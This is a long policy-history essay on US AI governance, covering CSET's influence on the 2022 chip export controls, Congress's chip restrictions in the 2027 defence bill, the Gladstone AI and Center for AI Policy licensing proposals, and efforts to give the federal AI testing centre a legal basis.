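Murdick's view of language models has held up less well. He doubted that they mattered much to competition with China, reasoning that a government so determined to control information would not make unpredictable chatbots a priority. Chinese companies went on to release some of the strongest openly available models in the world. In the same testimony, though, he asked for a permanent, well-funded office to monitor foreign technology, which is a sensible precaution because forecasts like these can be wrong.

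### From a 2019 brief to the rules of October 2022

An export control requires a seller to get a government licence before sending a listed product abroad. In CSET's *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, Khan (2019) looked for the point in the chip supply chain where such a control would hurt China most, and settled on photolithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML made the most advanced machines, which cost more than $100 million each, and its only competitor in the next best type was Nikon of Japan.

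The United States already required licences for these machines, but officials often granted them. In an endnote, Khan suggested "presumptive denial", under which officials would refuse most or all applications for China. He estimated that without foreign equipment China's factories would eventually be limited to 90-nanometre chips at best. Smaller figures denote newer generations of chip technology, and leading AI chips were then at 16 nanometres or below. He also thought China very unlikely to build a competitive lithography industry within ten years. He thanked Jeff Alstott, among others, for comments.

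In *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, Khan (2021) turned the idea into a decision tree with eight main options. The United States and its allies would first deny China the equipment, materials and software it needed to build advanced chip factories. China would then have to keep importing its best chips, and the exporting countries could refuse to supply the Chinese military, supercomputing centres and human rights abusers while still selling to ordinary Chinese companies. Khan regarded those sales as essential, because private Chinese buyers were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on foreign chips, far more than the $15 billion a year Beijing spent subsidising its own industry. The revenue would help American and allied firms stay ahead.

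Khan also considered the cost to equipment makers. A control on all equipment at 45 nanometres and below would have put at risk a Chinese market worth about $9.6 billion in 2021. A 16-nanometre threshold would have put $1.1 billion at risk, and China was making no comprehensive effort to produce equipment at that level itself. He proposed that governments make up the lost profits by funding research at the affected firms, partly to persuade allies to join.

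The Commerce Department's rules, issued on 7 October 2022, restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of the equipment for making advanced chips. According to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, the rules were also meant to stop China from designing high-end chips and from building its own chipmaking machines. Officials had used most of the legal tools before, but separately, and now combined them. One was the foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to goods made abroad with American equipment or software.

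| Subject | Khan's 2021 plan | October 2022 rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equipment for advanced factories | Deny it below a chosen threshold, with 16 nm as one option | Licence needed for factories making logic chips at 16 or 14 nm and below |
| Licence decisions | Presume denial for Chinese-owned factories; exempt existing allied-owned ones | Presumed denial for Chinese-owned factories; case by case for multinationals |
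| Chips made abroad with American tools | Use the foreign direct product rule, narrowly | Rule extended to advanced AI chips and supercomputers |
| AI chips for civilian buyers in China | Broadly permit | Licence needed for the most powerful chips, whoever the buyer |
| Allies | Act together | The United States acted alone |
| Cloud computing | Vet large customers and possibly require licences | Not covered |

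The part on chipmaking equipment looks very like Khan's plan. He had published the same fairly distinctive combination 21 months earlier: a threshold at 16 nanometres, a presumption of denial and gentler treatment for foreign-owned factories. He also left CSET to work on technology at the National Security Council and the Commerce Department under Biden. However, the administration rejected his advice on sales of AI chips. He had wanted to keep Chinese companies as customers, but the administration cut them off along with the Chinese military.

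CSET did not invent the strategy. In 2019 the Dutch government declined to renew ASML's licence to ship its most advanced machine to China. In 2020 the Trump administration used an expanded foreign direct product rule against Huawei, and Khan cited the result as evidence that the tool worked. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* traces key parts of the strategy to Trump's first term. CSET most likely gave officials a detailed map of the supply chain and a sensible way to combine measures that some of them already favoured.

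The Commerce Department widened the controls in October 2023 after concluding that the slightly slower chips Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers were nearly as good for training AI models (CSIS, 2025). Critics have a more basic complaint about the controls on equipment. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* argues that broad unilateral US restrictions pushed Chinese factories to replace American machines with ones from China or third countries. Khan had warned of this, so he wanted producing countries to act together. Japan and the Netherlands added their own controls in 2023, but American firms had already begun losing business.

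The case for the chip restrictions is that they limit China's computing power. In *Countering China's Challenge*, CSIS judged it possible, "perhaps even likely", that without the restrictions the first cluster of a million AI chips would have been built in China. Nobody can test that, but executives at two leading Chinese AI companies have called the shortage of advanced chips a handicap, and they had no obvious reason to make American policy look effective.

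### Matheny, Buchanan and the Intergovernmental Personnel Act

The White House took on CSET's people as well as its ideas. Matheny started there in March 2021. Documents that the Washington Examiner published in April 2026 show that he brought in Ben Buchanan, who ran CSET's project on cybersecurity and AI, to help shape the administration's AI policy. Buchanan became director for technology and national security at the National Security Council and later White House special adviser on AI, the title he held when he appeared in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024). The news site Semafor called him "one of the key architects" of the limits on chip exports.

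Matheny borrowed him from Georgetown under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. Ho, Martin and O'Connell (2024) call the practice "governing by assignment" and consider it an important response to the government's shortage of experts, especially in science and technology. They found that legal scholars had almost entirely overlooked it.

In December 2022 Politico reported that FAS was funding more than two dozen White House jobs, with salaries covered by the firm of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, according to The Washington Times (2022). Grassley (2023), a Republican senator, then wrote to the White House science office about possible conflicts of interest. In Buchanan's case, by contrast, Georgetown kept paying his salary and benefits but the federal government reimbursed the university every month, so taxpayers bore the cost rather than CSET's donors.

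The conflict-of-interest charge is based on a series of connections. Open Philanthropy supplied nearly all of CSET's funding between 2019 and 2021. Most of that money came from Moskovitz, who invested in Anthropic at about the time Matheny and Buchanan entered the White House. Buchanan then worked on chip restrictions, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep export controls. Cruz made a broader version of this argument in several letters in 2024, claiming that large AI companies were "influencing the Biden administration's AI policy from the inside" through borrowed staff.

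Buchanan replied that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that both Biden and Trump had used the Act to hire AI experts.

The dates support him on the main point. Khan proposed presumptive denial in December 2019, before Anthropic existed, so Moskovitz's investment cannot explain where the policy came from. A narrower concern remains, because Buchanan was on leave from a university whose technology centre depended on one donor, and that donor owned part of a company that could benefit from keeping chips away from Chinese competitors. If borrowed staff had to publish their home institution's main funders, outsiders could judge such cases without waiting four years.

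### The controls of 2022 and the rule Trump cancelled

The Washington Examiner described Buchanan's part in restricting exports to China and then wrote that the Trump administration had rescinded "the rule restricting chip exports". This confuses two policies. The October 2022 controls applied mainly to China and stayed in force, with amendments. Trump cancelled the AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration had issued in its last days, in January 2025. That rule would have placed licensing requirements and other limits on AI chip exports to all but 18 close allies, according to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation's *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* (2025). The foundation is a think tank that generally favours lighter rules for technology companies.

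Khan's 2021 plan asked governments to reduce "overbroad or unilateral export controls". The diffusion rule was both overbroad and unilateral, and nothing in the plan resembles its worldwide licensing.

Trump's policy towards China changed direction several times. In April 2025 his administration restricted the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. Nvidia reported a loss of $5.5 billion, and ITIF (2025) objected that the decision would speed up China's efforts to supply itself with chips. The administration reversed the restriction that summer and later allowed sales of the more powerful H200 as well. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, described members of Congress trying to tighten the limits while the White House was loosening them.

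### Chips in the defence bill

The annual defence authorisation bill was Congress's best opportunity to restrict chip exports, because it has passed every year for more than half a century. A first attempt, the Gain AI Act, failed in 2025 when Nvidia led a lobbying campaign, with White House support, that got it removed from the bill, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, tried again with the AI Overwatch Act, which was included in the Senate's version in July 2026, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Lawmakers in both parties backed two other bills, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act.

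On 8 December 2026 House Republicans released the final text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (US House of Representatives, 2026), which included versions of all three. It would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips, according to a former White House official quoted in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Congress would get 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The administration was still allowing exports of the H200, one generation older than Blackwell, case by case, so the ban would mainly stop the president from allowing Blackwell sales without Congress.

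The MATCH Act deals with chipmaking equipment, the subject of CSET's original brief. It would give allies 150 days to bring their controls into line with American ones, which would affect ASML and Tokyo Electron in particular. Negotiators softened the original bill by replacing an outright ban on ASML servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement to get American permission. Khan had wanted the producing countries to agree on controls in a new joint forum, while the bill would use a deadline and a threat to reach the same alignment.

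The Chip Security Act is meant to catch smuggling by making exporters track their chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examined the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version gave the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism", which could be software that checks a chip's location or just a periodic inspection of the buyer's premises. Rehman, who has no legal training, pointed out that a smuggler who can predict an inspection can move the evidence first. This is a good objection, although "periodic" inspections could still be unannounced.

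Two of these ideas have clear precedents in Khan's 2021 report. He warned that Chinese customers could get around chip controls by renting computing power from cloud companies, and proposed that sellers report who was buying AI chips and how many. But his case for selling to civilian companies has lost ground among think tanks as well as in Congress. *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*, by the conservative group American Compass, calls for a ban on all sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) argued that factories cannot expand fast enough to meet demand, so every chip sold to China is one fewer for American companies and allies. That argument was much weaker in 2021, when Khan was worried about American firms losing customers. These publications show which groups favoured tighter limits,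 but they are poor evidence of who wrote the bills.

A scandal probably did more than any report to move the bills in December. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that prosecutors were investigating over chip smuggling. American officials alleged that she had links to Chinese intelligence. On 3 December Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*), but maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law. Tim Scott, the committee's chairman and the last lawmaker whose consent the bills needed, had approved their inclusion shortly before the hearing. The text came out five days after the hearing, when the House was preparing to vote within the week.

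## The licensing plans of Gladstone AI and the Center for AI Policy

Export controls limit who can buy advanced chips. Two proposals from early 2024 would also have required American companies to get permission before using such chips to train a powerful AI model. One was a report Gladstone AI wrote for the State Department, and the other was a model bill from the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small lobbying group in Washington. Both proposed a new licensing agency, under the same name.

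### Gladstone's plan for the State Department

Work on the plan began in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, according to VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines*. Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) presented the result in *Defense in Depth* in February 2024, after talking to more than 200 people, including American, British and Canadian officials, security specialists, and contacts at cloud companies and the leading AI developers. The cover carries a disclaimer that the authors alone are responsible for the contents and that their views do not reflect those of the State Department.

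The authors worried that someone would use advanced AI as a weapon, possibly after stealing it, and that developers would lose control of a system they had built. They organized their proposals into five "lines of effort", roughly in the order they wanted the government to act.

1. Over one to three years, the executive branch would set up an observatory to monitor advanced AI, impose interim safeguards on developers, create a task force to oversee them and tighten controls on the chip supply chain.
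2. Agencies would train their staff, agree on warning signs of an AI emergency and write contingency plans.
3. The government would fund safety research and develop technical standards.
4. Congress would create a Frontier AI Systems Administration with power to write rules and issue licences, and would make developers legally liable for harm.
5. Diplomats would seek a treaty, an international agency to verify compliance and joint control of the supply chain with allies.

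The interim safeguards had an uncertain legal basis. According to *On the Gladstone Report*, by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, the report listed four statutes the president might use, including the Defense Production Act, but warned that they might not apply. In that case, it proposed asking companies to comply voluntarily, which Mowshowitz thought they would refuse to do.

### Gladstone's compute tiers

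The plan measures safety partly by "breakout time", a term used in nuclear arms control. Here it means how long someone would need to train a model from scratch to match the best existing one. Contingency planners would decide how much warning they needed, and regulators would limit computation to provide it. The plan's example aims for 18 months to match GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, under worst-case assumptions.

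That is strict, because a regulator who wanted an 18-month delay would have to worry about quite small clusters. An outside estimate puts GPT-4's training at about 2.1 × 10^25 operations. Spread over 18 months, that is about 4.4 × 10^17 operations a second, which about 440 Nvidia H100 chips could deliver at their theoretical maximum, or 1,100 at a more realistic 40 per cent.

Mowshowitz sets out the tiers in the example. MMLU, which appears in two of them, is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

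| Tier | Computation used in training | Treatment | Models of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Below 10^23 operations | No licence | Most AI systems |
| 2 | 10^23 to 10^24 | Some duties, including a check of the model's MMLU score | |
| 3 | 10^24 to 10^25, or a score of 70% on MMLU | Approval needed; weights kept secure | GPT-3.5 |
| 4 | Above 10^25 | Forbidden for now, because of the risk of losing control | GPT-4, Gemini Ultra |

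These example limits would have banned the training of models that millions of people were already using. *Time* magazine described the ceiling as just above GPT-4's level, so the published accounts disagree about whether GPT-4 was above or below it. Edouard Harris replied to Mowshowitz that all the thresholds were only examples, meant to show how a regulator could calculate consistent limits, and that any figure would soon be out of date. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but said that readers would treat the numbers as a proposal anyway. He thought that licensing should probably start at 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in Biden's order, and that a ban below 10^27 was unrealistic.

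Later events support his position on the compute threshold. In July 2024 Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, which it had trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. No catastrophe followed, and blocking the model with a ban at 10^25 would have been a considerable loss.

The report also proposed strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it was not negligent. A developer could avoid strict liability by volunteering for the tier 3 rules. In an emergency the agency could suspend licences or halt AI development generally, and companies could sue for their losses if the action was unjustified. The report also proposed controls on publishing research that makes AI more capable.

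Gladstone AI (2024) condensed its plan into a guide for Congress, published on 6 June 2024 as the first in a series of briefings. The company asked lawmakers to explore licensing, liability and whistleblower protection, the last of which is not in the original plan's summary. In the same announcement, it described itself as the first company to deliver a GPT-4-powered application to the US Air Force, so it was a government supplier as well as an adviser.

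### The Center for AI Policy's bill

Four volunteers with no political experience launched CAIP in June 2023 as a 501(c)(4) organisation, which can lobby without limit. On its 11 March page for the *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), CAIP said its bill corresponded to Gladstone's fourth line of effort and that it was "proud to be working alongside Gladstone AI". This explains why both plans use the same name for the agency, though it is unclear which group thought of it. CAIP formally launched the bill on 9 April with the Center for AI Policy's *Release* (2024).

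Mowshowitz read the bill clause by clause in *RTFB*. Its four tiers depended less on computation than Gladstone's did:

- Low concern: at first, any model whose final training run used less than 10^24 operations. The bill placed no restrictions on these.
- Medium concern: at first, models at or above that level that did not belong in a higher tier. The developer would register its training plan in advance and test the model every month. If the model scored 80 per cent on any of certain benchmarks, the developer would have to stop training and report it.
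- High concern: models with at least one capability that could pose a major security risk, or models at or very near the frontier. These needed permits.
- Extremely high concern: the agency would have 12 months to define this tier and 30 months to set rules for deployment. It would consider, for instance, whether the developer had a mathematical proof that the system would behave as intended. Nobody could supply one for a frontier model, so the tier would probably have worked as a ban.

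A developer of a high-concern model would need separate permits for the hardware, the training run, possession of the weights and deployment. The developer would have to apply again before adding substantially to a cluster, giving a model features that the training permit did not mention or opening it to a very different group of users. Existing systems would be exempt, and developers of specialised tools such as fraud detectors and weather models could use a form less than two pages long.

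Three officials, chosen at random from a pool of "AI judges", would decide each application within 60days. They would score it on factors such as the developer's insurance, its plan for detecting incidents and its record of predicting what its models could do. A training application would also need a compute budget and a plan to prevent the model from escaping. A rejected applicant could appeal to a board and then to the courts. Mowshowitz thought this structure protected the wrong side, because a company could try again after a refusal but nobody could undo a mistaken approval.

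The liability rules were very strict. Victims and the government could sue, any one of several responsible companies might have to pay the full damages, and courts could add punitive damages. A developer could not argue in its defence that its model was open source or that nobody could have foreseen the model's misbehaviour. Training a model after the agency had refused a permit, or defying an emergency order, was a felony with a sentence of 10 to 25 years. Using or improving a frontier model without a permit was only a misdemeanour, which gave a reckless developer an incentive not to apply.

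In an emergency the president could suspend permits, seize model weights and impose a general moratorium for up to a year, and Congress would have to approve any extension. The agency could also act before the president did. Jason Green-Lowe, who was CAIP's executive director, wrote in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that the agency's emergency measures would lapse after two months without presidential approval.

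### Arguments over licensing by compute

Licensing makes the most sense if the worst harms are irreversible. A court can award damages after an accident, but it cannot recover stolen weights or compensate the victims of a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer. Large training runs are also a practical place to intervene, because few companies can afford them and each requires many chips. Mowshowitz argued that if dangerous models spread freely, governments would end up policing every device able to run one, which would be far more intrusive than licensing. Voluntary promises are a weak substitute. Green-Lowe wrote in 2025 that a single developer can undermine them by defecting, and he cited OpenAI's abandoned promise to spend a fifth of its computing power on safety research.

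A compute threshold, however, gets weaker as training becomes more efficient, which was one of Omaar's objections to the reporting rule. A legal limit also gives developers another reason to make training more efficient. Commenters on Mowshowitz's article argued that a threshold low enough to cover dangerous future models would look absurdly strict today. In comments to a California working group on frontier models, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) warned that a law may also keep covering large models after experience has shown that they pose little risk, while missing smaller models that have learned from a stronger one or that use extra computation when answering.

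Both plans dealt with this by letting the agency change the thresholds. CAIP's bill required a yearly review of the high-concern thresholds. This is a good answer to the technical problem, but it gives unelected officials a great deal of power, which was the critics' main objection to the bill.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a group that favours light regulation of new technology, called the bill the most authoritarian technology legislation he had ever read. Under the Congressional Review Act, Congress can cancel an agency's rule, and the agency may not then issue one that is substantially the same. CAIP's bill would have treated a new rule as different if it changed one important threshold or consequence by 20 per cent. Another clause would have stopped courts from striking down a stricter rule unless there was clear and convincing evidence that doing so would create no major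 security risk or that the agency had exceeded its authority. Mowshowitz supported much of the bill but wanted the 20 per cent clause removed. An experienced political operative he consulted called the draft "a very good v1" and mainly objected to creating a new agency instead of using an existing one.

The critique in Reason, a libertarian magazine, added that the agency would be funded by its own fees and fines, so it would have a motive to impose them and Congress would have less control over its budget. Green-Lowe's letter in reply did not address the agency's funding. He wrote that the bill explicitly exempted harmless systems such as weather models, though the short form that Mowshowitz describes is an easier application and not quite an exemption.

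The bill also risked letting the largest developers capture the agency. Panels would score an applicant's resources and reputation, which would favour established companies and could let officials punish one they disliked. The bill barred senior officials from owning AI shares or having worked at a frontier developer in the previous three years. Those rules would reduce corruption, but an honest panel could still prefer a company it knew.

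Developers of open models had the most reason to object. Once a model's weights are public, its developer cannot trace its users, stop others from modifying it or shut it down, and the bill required panels to consider all three. Green-Lowe answered that open projects would pay no application fees and that regulators had to treat them fairly. But a project exempt from the fee could still have no realistic chance of a permit. Mowshowitz, who favoured restrictions, said that high-concern models with public weights could not satisfy the criteria. NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications, instead recommended collecting evidence on open models, comparing it with set thresholds and restricting the models only if the risks justified it.

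Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint", meaning that the government would block speech before it is published. American courts presume that such restraints are invalid unless the threat is direct, immediate and irreparable. The charge fits Gladstone's controls on research papers well. Whether running a training job on thousands of chips counts as speech is less clear, so the training permits might have survived. CAIP's drafters were more worried about the "major questions" doctrine, under which the Supreme Court expects Congress to clearly authorise very important regulations, so they wrote a clause declaring that Congress intended to delegate this much power.

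Gladstone's evidence was too thin to support its recommendations. People at AI companies had given Gladstone estimates of 4 to 20 per cent for the chance of a catastrophe with global and irreversible effects in 2024 alone. Mowshowitz found the question hard to interpret, since even an election can have such effects. Gladstone also quoted a few alarmed employees but did not report how many of the 200 or so people interviewed shared their view. One of these employees described a company that was testing more autonomous AI agents with no monitoring. Mowshowitz believed the general picture but thought it would not persuade an informed sceptic. No such catastrophe happened in 2024, but this is only weak evidence against the estimates, because even a 20 per cent risk leaves an 80 per cent chance of no catastrophe.

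Harris and colleagues acknowledged that the timing and degree of the risk were "highly uncertain" and that some of their recommendations might be flawed. They argued for a wide margin of safety because the worst outcomes would be permanent. That argument supports taking precautions, but a regulator cannot use it to decide whether to set the threshold at 10^25 operations or 10^27, and the cost of the policy depends heavily on that choice.

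Licensing could also send business to other countries. Mowshowitz expected Gladstone's example limits to drive AI development abroad, mostly to Britain and other friendly countries. Green-Lowe thought CAIP's rules would widen the American lead over China, because audits would slow American developers less than better security would slow the theft and copying of American models. That argument is plausible for audits that take a few weeks, but much less plausible for a ban.

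### What became of the proposals

Neither plan became law. When CAIP's bill was launched, Politico Pro reported that it was "so far without any congressional sponsors", according to the forum post *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). The bill probably never found one, since Green-Lowe mentioned no sponsor when he listed CAIP's achievements in detail in 2025 while asking for donations.

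CAIP held 406 meetings with congressional offices in under two years, and Green-Lowe wrote that three offices had accepted its edits to their own draft bills, for example to strengthen a safety office or keep its officials financially independent. He would not name the offices, so outsiders cannot check the claim, and none of the three bills passed.

Congress began to consider federal oversight of frontier models. Mitt Romney had told Alstott and Murdick that senators would not work out the details themselves. In April 2024, he and three colleagues published a two-page framework, which he turned into a bill that December. The bill, S. 5616, would have created an AI Safety Review Office. It was narrower than CAIP's bill, covering weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks but not loss of control. CAIP endorsed S. 5616, but that does not show that it helped write the bill.

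In April 2025 CAIP published a second version of its bill, intended to appeal more to Republicans. CAIP's *Model Legislation* (2025) based permits on audits by independent private firms. A small government office would review the audits and could block a model's deployment if they were inadequate. Private groups could sue only over disasters that had caused them at least $1 billion in tangible damage. Green-Lowe said congressional staff were interested in mandatory audits but ended meetings quickly if anyone mentioned banning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

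CAIP ran out of money soon afterwards, and Kraus announced in *AI Policy Weekly #77* that it was closing. Much of the volunteer team had left shortly after the first professional hires, and the group had reached its full staff of ten only in January 2025. In their last normal week, the staff finished an estimate of what the bill would cost the government and companies. Green-Lowe spent his last months there writing a series of essays arguing that donors worried about AI gave too much to research and too little to advocacy.

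### Approval powers in the bills of 2025 and 2026

Later federal proposals kept some government power over frontier models but mostly avoided a general licence. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) describes a bill that would require developers to give an Energy Department programme information about their systems before deploying them. The author welcomed the bill personally, not on behalf of MIRI, a research institute that considers advanced AI an extinction risk.

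The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. That is 100 times the level at which duties began under CAIP's 2024 bill, and ten times the ceiling in Gladstone's example. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the act, does not include a permit to train among the main parts it lists, which are transparency, independent audits, incident reporting, an emergency authority and limits on state law.

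The act is closer to CAIP's 2025 version than to either 2024 plan, because the act and the 2025 version both rely on outside auditors and give the government emergency powers. But CAIP had closed a year earlier, and Murdick, Toner and Fathom had also promoted outside checks. Nothing in the public record shows that the sponsors worked from CAIP's text.

CAIP's argument for emergency powers has held up better than its argument for a permit system. Green-Lowe warned in 2025 that a government without clear legal authority might underreact or overreact to an AI emergency. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. LawAI criticised the government for improvising with powers designed for other purposes and for giving the company no due process. It wanted Congress to legislate as soon as possible.

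## FAS and the legal basis of the federal AI testing centre

CAIP tried to create a whole agency with one bill, whereas FAS mostly publishes smaller proposals that an existing agency could carry out, each with a cost attached. In 2024 FAS asked outside experts for AI measures that Congress could take up, and published 15 of their memos. *New Legislative Proposals to Deploy Artificial Intelligence Strategically* (2024) lists six on education, four on research and industry, three on trust and safety, and two on health care.

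One of the safety memos, *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), proposed a voluntary hub for reporting AI incidents, preferably at NIST, for $10–25 million a year. Companies that found a dangerous ability or a security flaw in their models had no standard way to tell the government, and the people running public databases of AI incidents relied mainly on news reports. Contributors to the hub could hide their identity from everyone except its staff, and might get earlier or fuller access to other people's reports in return for contributing. The proposal was based on aviation, where NASA collects confidential safety reports for the Federal Aviation Administration so that pilots do not have to admit mistakes directly to their regulator.

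Three months later, House members introduced a much weaker measure, the House Science Committee Democrats' *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024). It would have had NIST add AI flaws to its vulnerability database and study whether voluntary incident reporting was needed. The bill probably owed little to the memo, since its drafting file is named "SECURE_AI" and Croxton and colleagues had already discussed a Senate bill called the Secure AI Act. The House bill expired with that Congress. In 2026 Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would require reports of high-risk incidents, according to PYMNTS.

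Three researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, wrote FAS's *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*. They wanted to give defenders time to prepare after a developer discovers a dangerous capability and before it becomes public. Under their proposal, Congress would give the Commerce Department's export control bureau $8 million a year to receive between 100 and 1,000 reports and pass them to the agencies with the right expertise. Developers would have to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. In their example, a company finds that its model can break into computer systems without help, and the government then uses the model to find and patch weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

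The memo warned that the next administration might overturn the reporting duties in Biden's order, and Trump did so the following January. Congress never gave the bureau the job. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with hacking abilities much like those in the memo's example, and then restricted its release, as FAS recounted when it introduced its 2026 fellows. The memo had predicted the problem well, but the government still had no clearinghouse to deal with it.

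FAS's AI safety fellowship teaches the same method and is aimed particularly at people with limited public policy experience. Fellows receive $5,000 for about five hours a week from 30 September 2026 to 28 February 2027, according to FAS's *AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship*. Each must publish a memo with a plan for persuading the officials who could act on it, and FAS may pay another $1,000 for the most specific and actionable memo. The fellows will present their work in Washington in February, so it is too early to judge the results. A fellow in an earlier group wrote about the weakness of the federal body that tests frontier models.

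### A testing body without a statute

NIST launched the US AI Safety Institute in late 2023 to help carry out Biden's order. Its job was to develop tests and voluntary guidelines, and it examined models that developers agreed to share. More than 280 organisations eventually joined its research consortium, according to NIST (2026), and FAS was among the early members.

Congress had not created the institute. The Center for AI Policy's *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* warned that the department could therefore change the institute's mission or close it without a vote. The institute survived the revocation of Biden's order, but in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He kept the voluntary testing and put more emphasis on national security and American competitiveness. Trump's AI Action Plan then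 gave CAISI more work, including evaluation guidelines for federal agencies.

CAISI's funding did not match these duties. Its budget was $10 million a year in mid-2025, about a tenth of its British counterpart's, according to FAS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*. If each employee cost $250,000 with overheads, this budget would pay for 40 people and no computing. Recruitment is also hard because AI companies pay much more. According to FAS's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, a new PhD at an AI company often earns twice the pay cap for most government workers, and a senior researcher earns at least five times the cap. CAISI also lost two prominent figures, Chris Fall and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in the summer of 2026.

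The fellow's 2025 memo proposed an enlarged centre, "CAISI+", with 80 to 150 technical staff. It would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. Much of the initial money would pay for a computing facility secure enough to protect developers' model weights from theft by foreign governments. The director would become the president's principal adviser on AI risks and could call emergency meetings of the National Security Council's committees. The fellow was more cautious about legal powers, asking the White House only to study whether CAISI needed subpoena power or a right of access to models.

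The laboratory memo proposed that Commerce sponsor a federally funded research centre, which could hire on better terms than federal pay rules allow. Existing procurement rules permit this, but Congress would have to fund it, and recent centres have taken about 18 months to establish. A small version might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. Another of FAS's 2024 memos, *A NIST Foundation to Support the Agency's AI Mandate*, proposed a charity that could raise private money for NIST, modelled on one that has raised $2.2 billion for public health programmes since 1995. Creating it would require an act of Congress, and AI companies that donated might gain influence over NIST. The memo's safeguards included bans on anonymous gifts and on donors managing projects.

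Even ordinary appropriations were hard to obtain. In April 2024 FAS, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the Center for AI Safety, the consumer group Public Knowledge and the software trade association BSA sent Congress a letter supporting NIST's request for $47.7 million for AI. More than 80 organisations, companies and universities signed it, according to FAS (2024). ARI's *Policy Recommendations* still urged the next Congress to fund the request in full. Anthropic and FLI joined FAS in signing a similar letter in May 2025, reproduced in Public Knowledge's *FY26 NIST Funding Coalition Letter House* (2025). An FAS memo of October 2026 reported that Congress had still not increased CAISI's budget, and expressed doubt that CAISI could test models within the 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows.

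### The bills of 2024 and 2026

The campaign for a statute began with another joint letter. ARI and the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include large technology companies, organised it with FAS's support. Fifty groups signed, and the organisers delivered it to the leaders of the Senate commerce and House science committees on 29 July 2024, according to FAS's announcement. Two days later the Senate committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have established the institute in law. The House committee approved its own version in September. Senators had already introduced their bill in April, so neither vote should be credited to the letter.

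A second letter that autumn had more than 60 signatories, according to Public Knowledge's *Letter in Support of AI Safety Institute Authorization*. Brad Carson, ARI's president, called authorisation the most important AI policy that Congress could pass before the end of the year. On 21 November, SIIA's *Group Letter to Congressional Leadership on AI Bills* (2024) asked the leaders of both chambers to act in the last weeks of the session. Neither bill reached a floor vote, and both expired on 3 January 2025. The two committees had approved different texts, and little time remained to reconcile them. The election probably mattered more, because Republicans had won both chambers and had promised to repeal Biden's order, so they had little reason to make one of its products permanent.

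The idea returned in 2026 as part of a much larger bill. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (GAAIA) as a discussion draft. Section 102 would establish CAISI by law and, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), move the centre out of NIST. In July, the sponsors introduced the frontier-model part as the FRONTIER Act, which would instead give the work to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

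| | GAAIA draft, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act as introduced, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Responsible body | CAISI, outside NIST | Under Secretary's office; no mention of CAISI |
| Basis in the text | A section of its own | One line in the definitions |
| Money | $100 million a year authorised for 2027–2029, plus fees from auditors and large developers | No authorisation; narrower fees |
| Hiring | Pay above the normal federal scale | No special authority |
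| Work | Voluntary standards, model evaluations, rules, auditor licences | Rules, incident reports, auditor licences |

In *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a critic on the forum LessWrong wrote that this office looked like a last-minute addition. The Commerce Secretary alone would appoint the Under Secretary, although every other under secretary in the department needs presidential nomination and Senate confirmation. The new official would have 180 days to write the main rules while also finding staff. The critic expected the sponsors to add funding and a section establishing the office later, but doubted that the office would get what GAAIA had offered CAISI.

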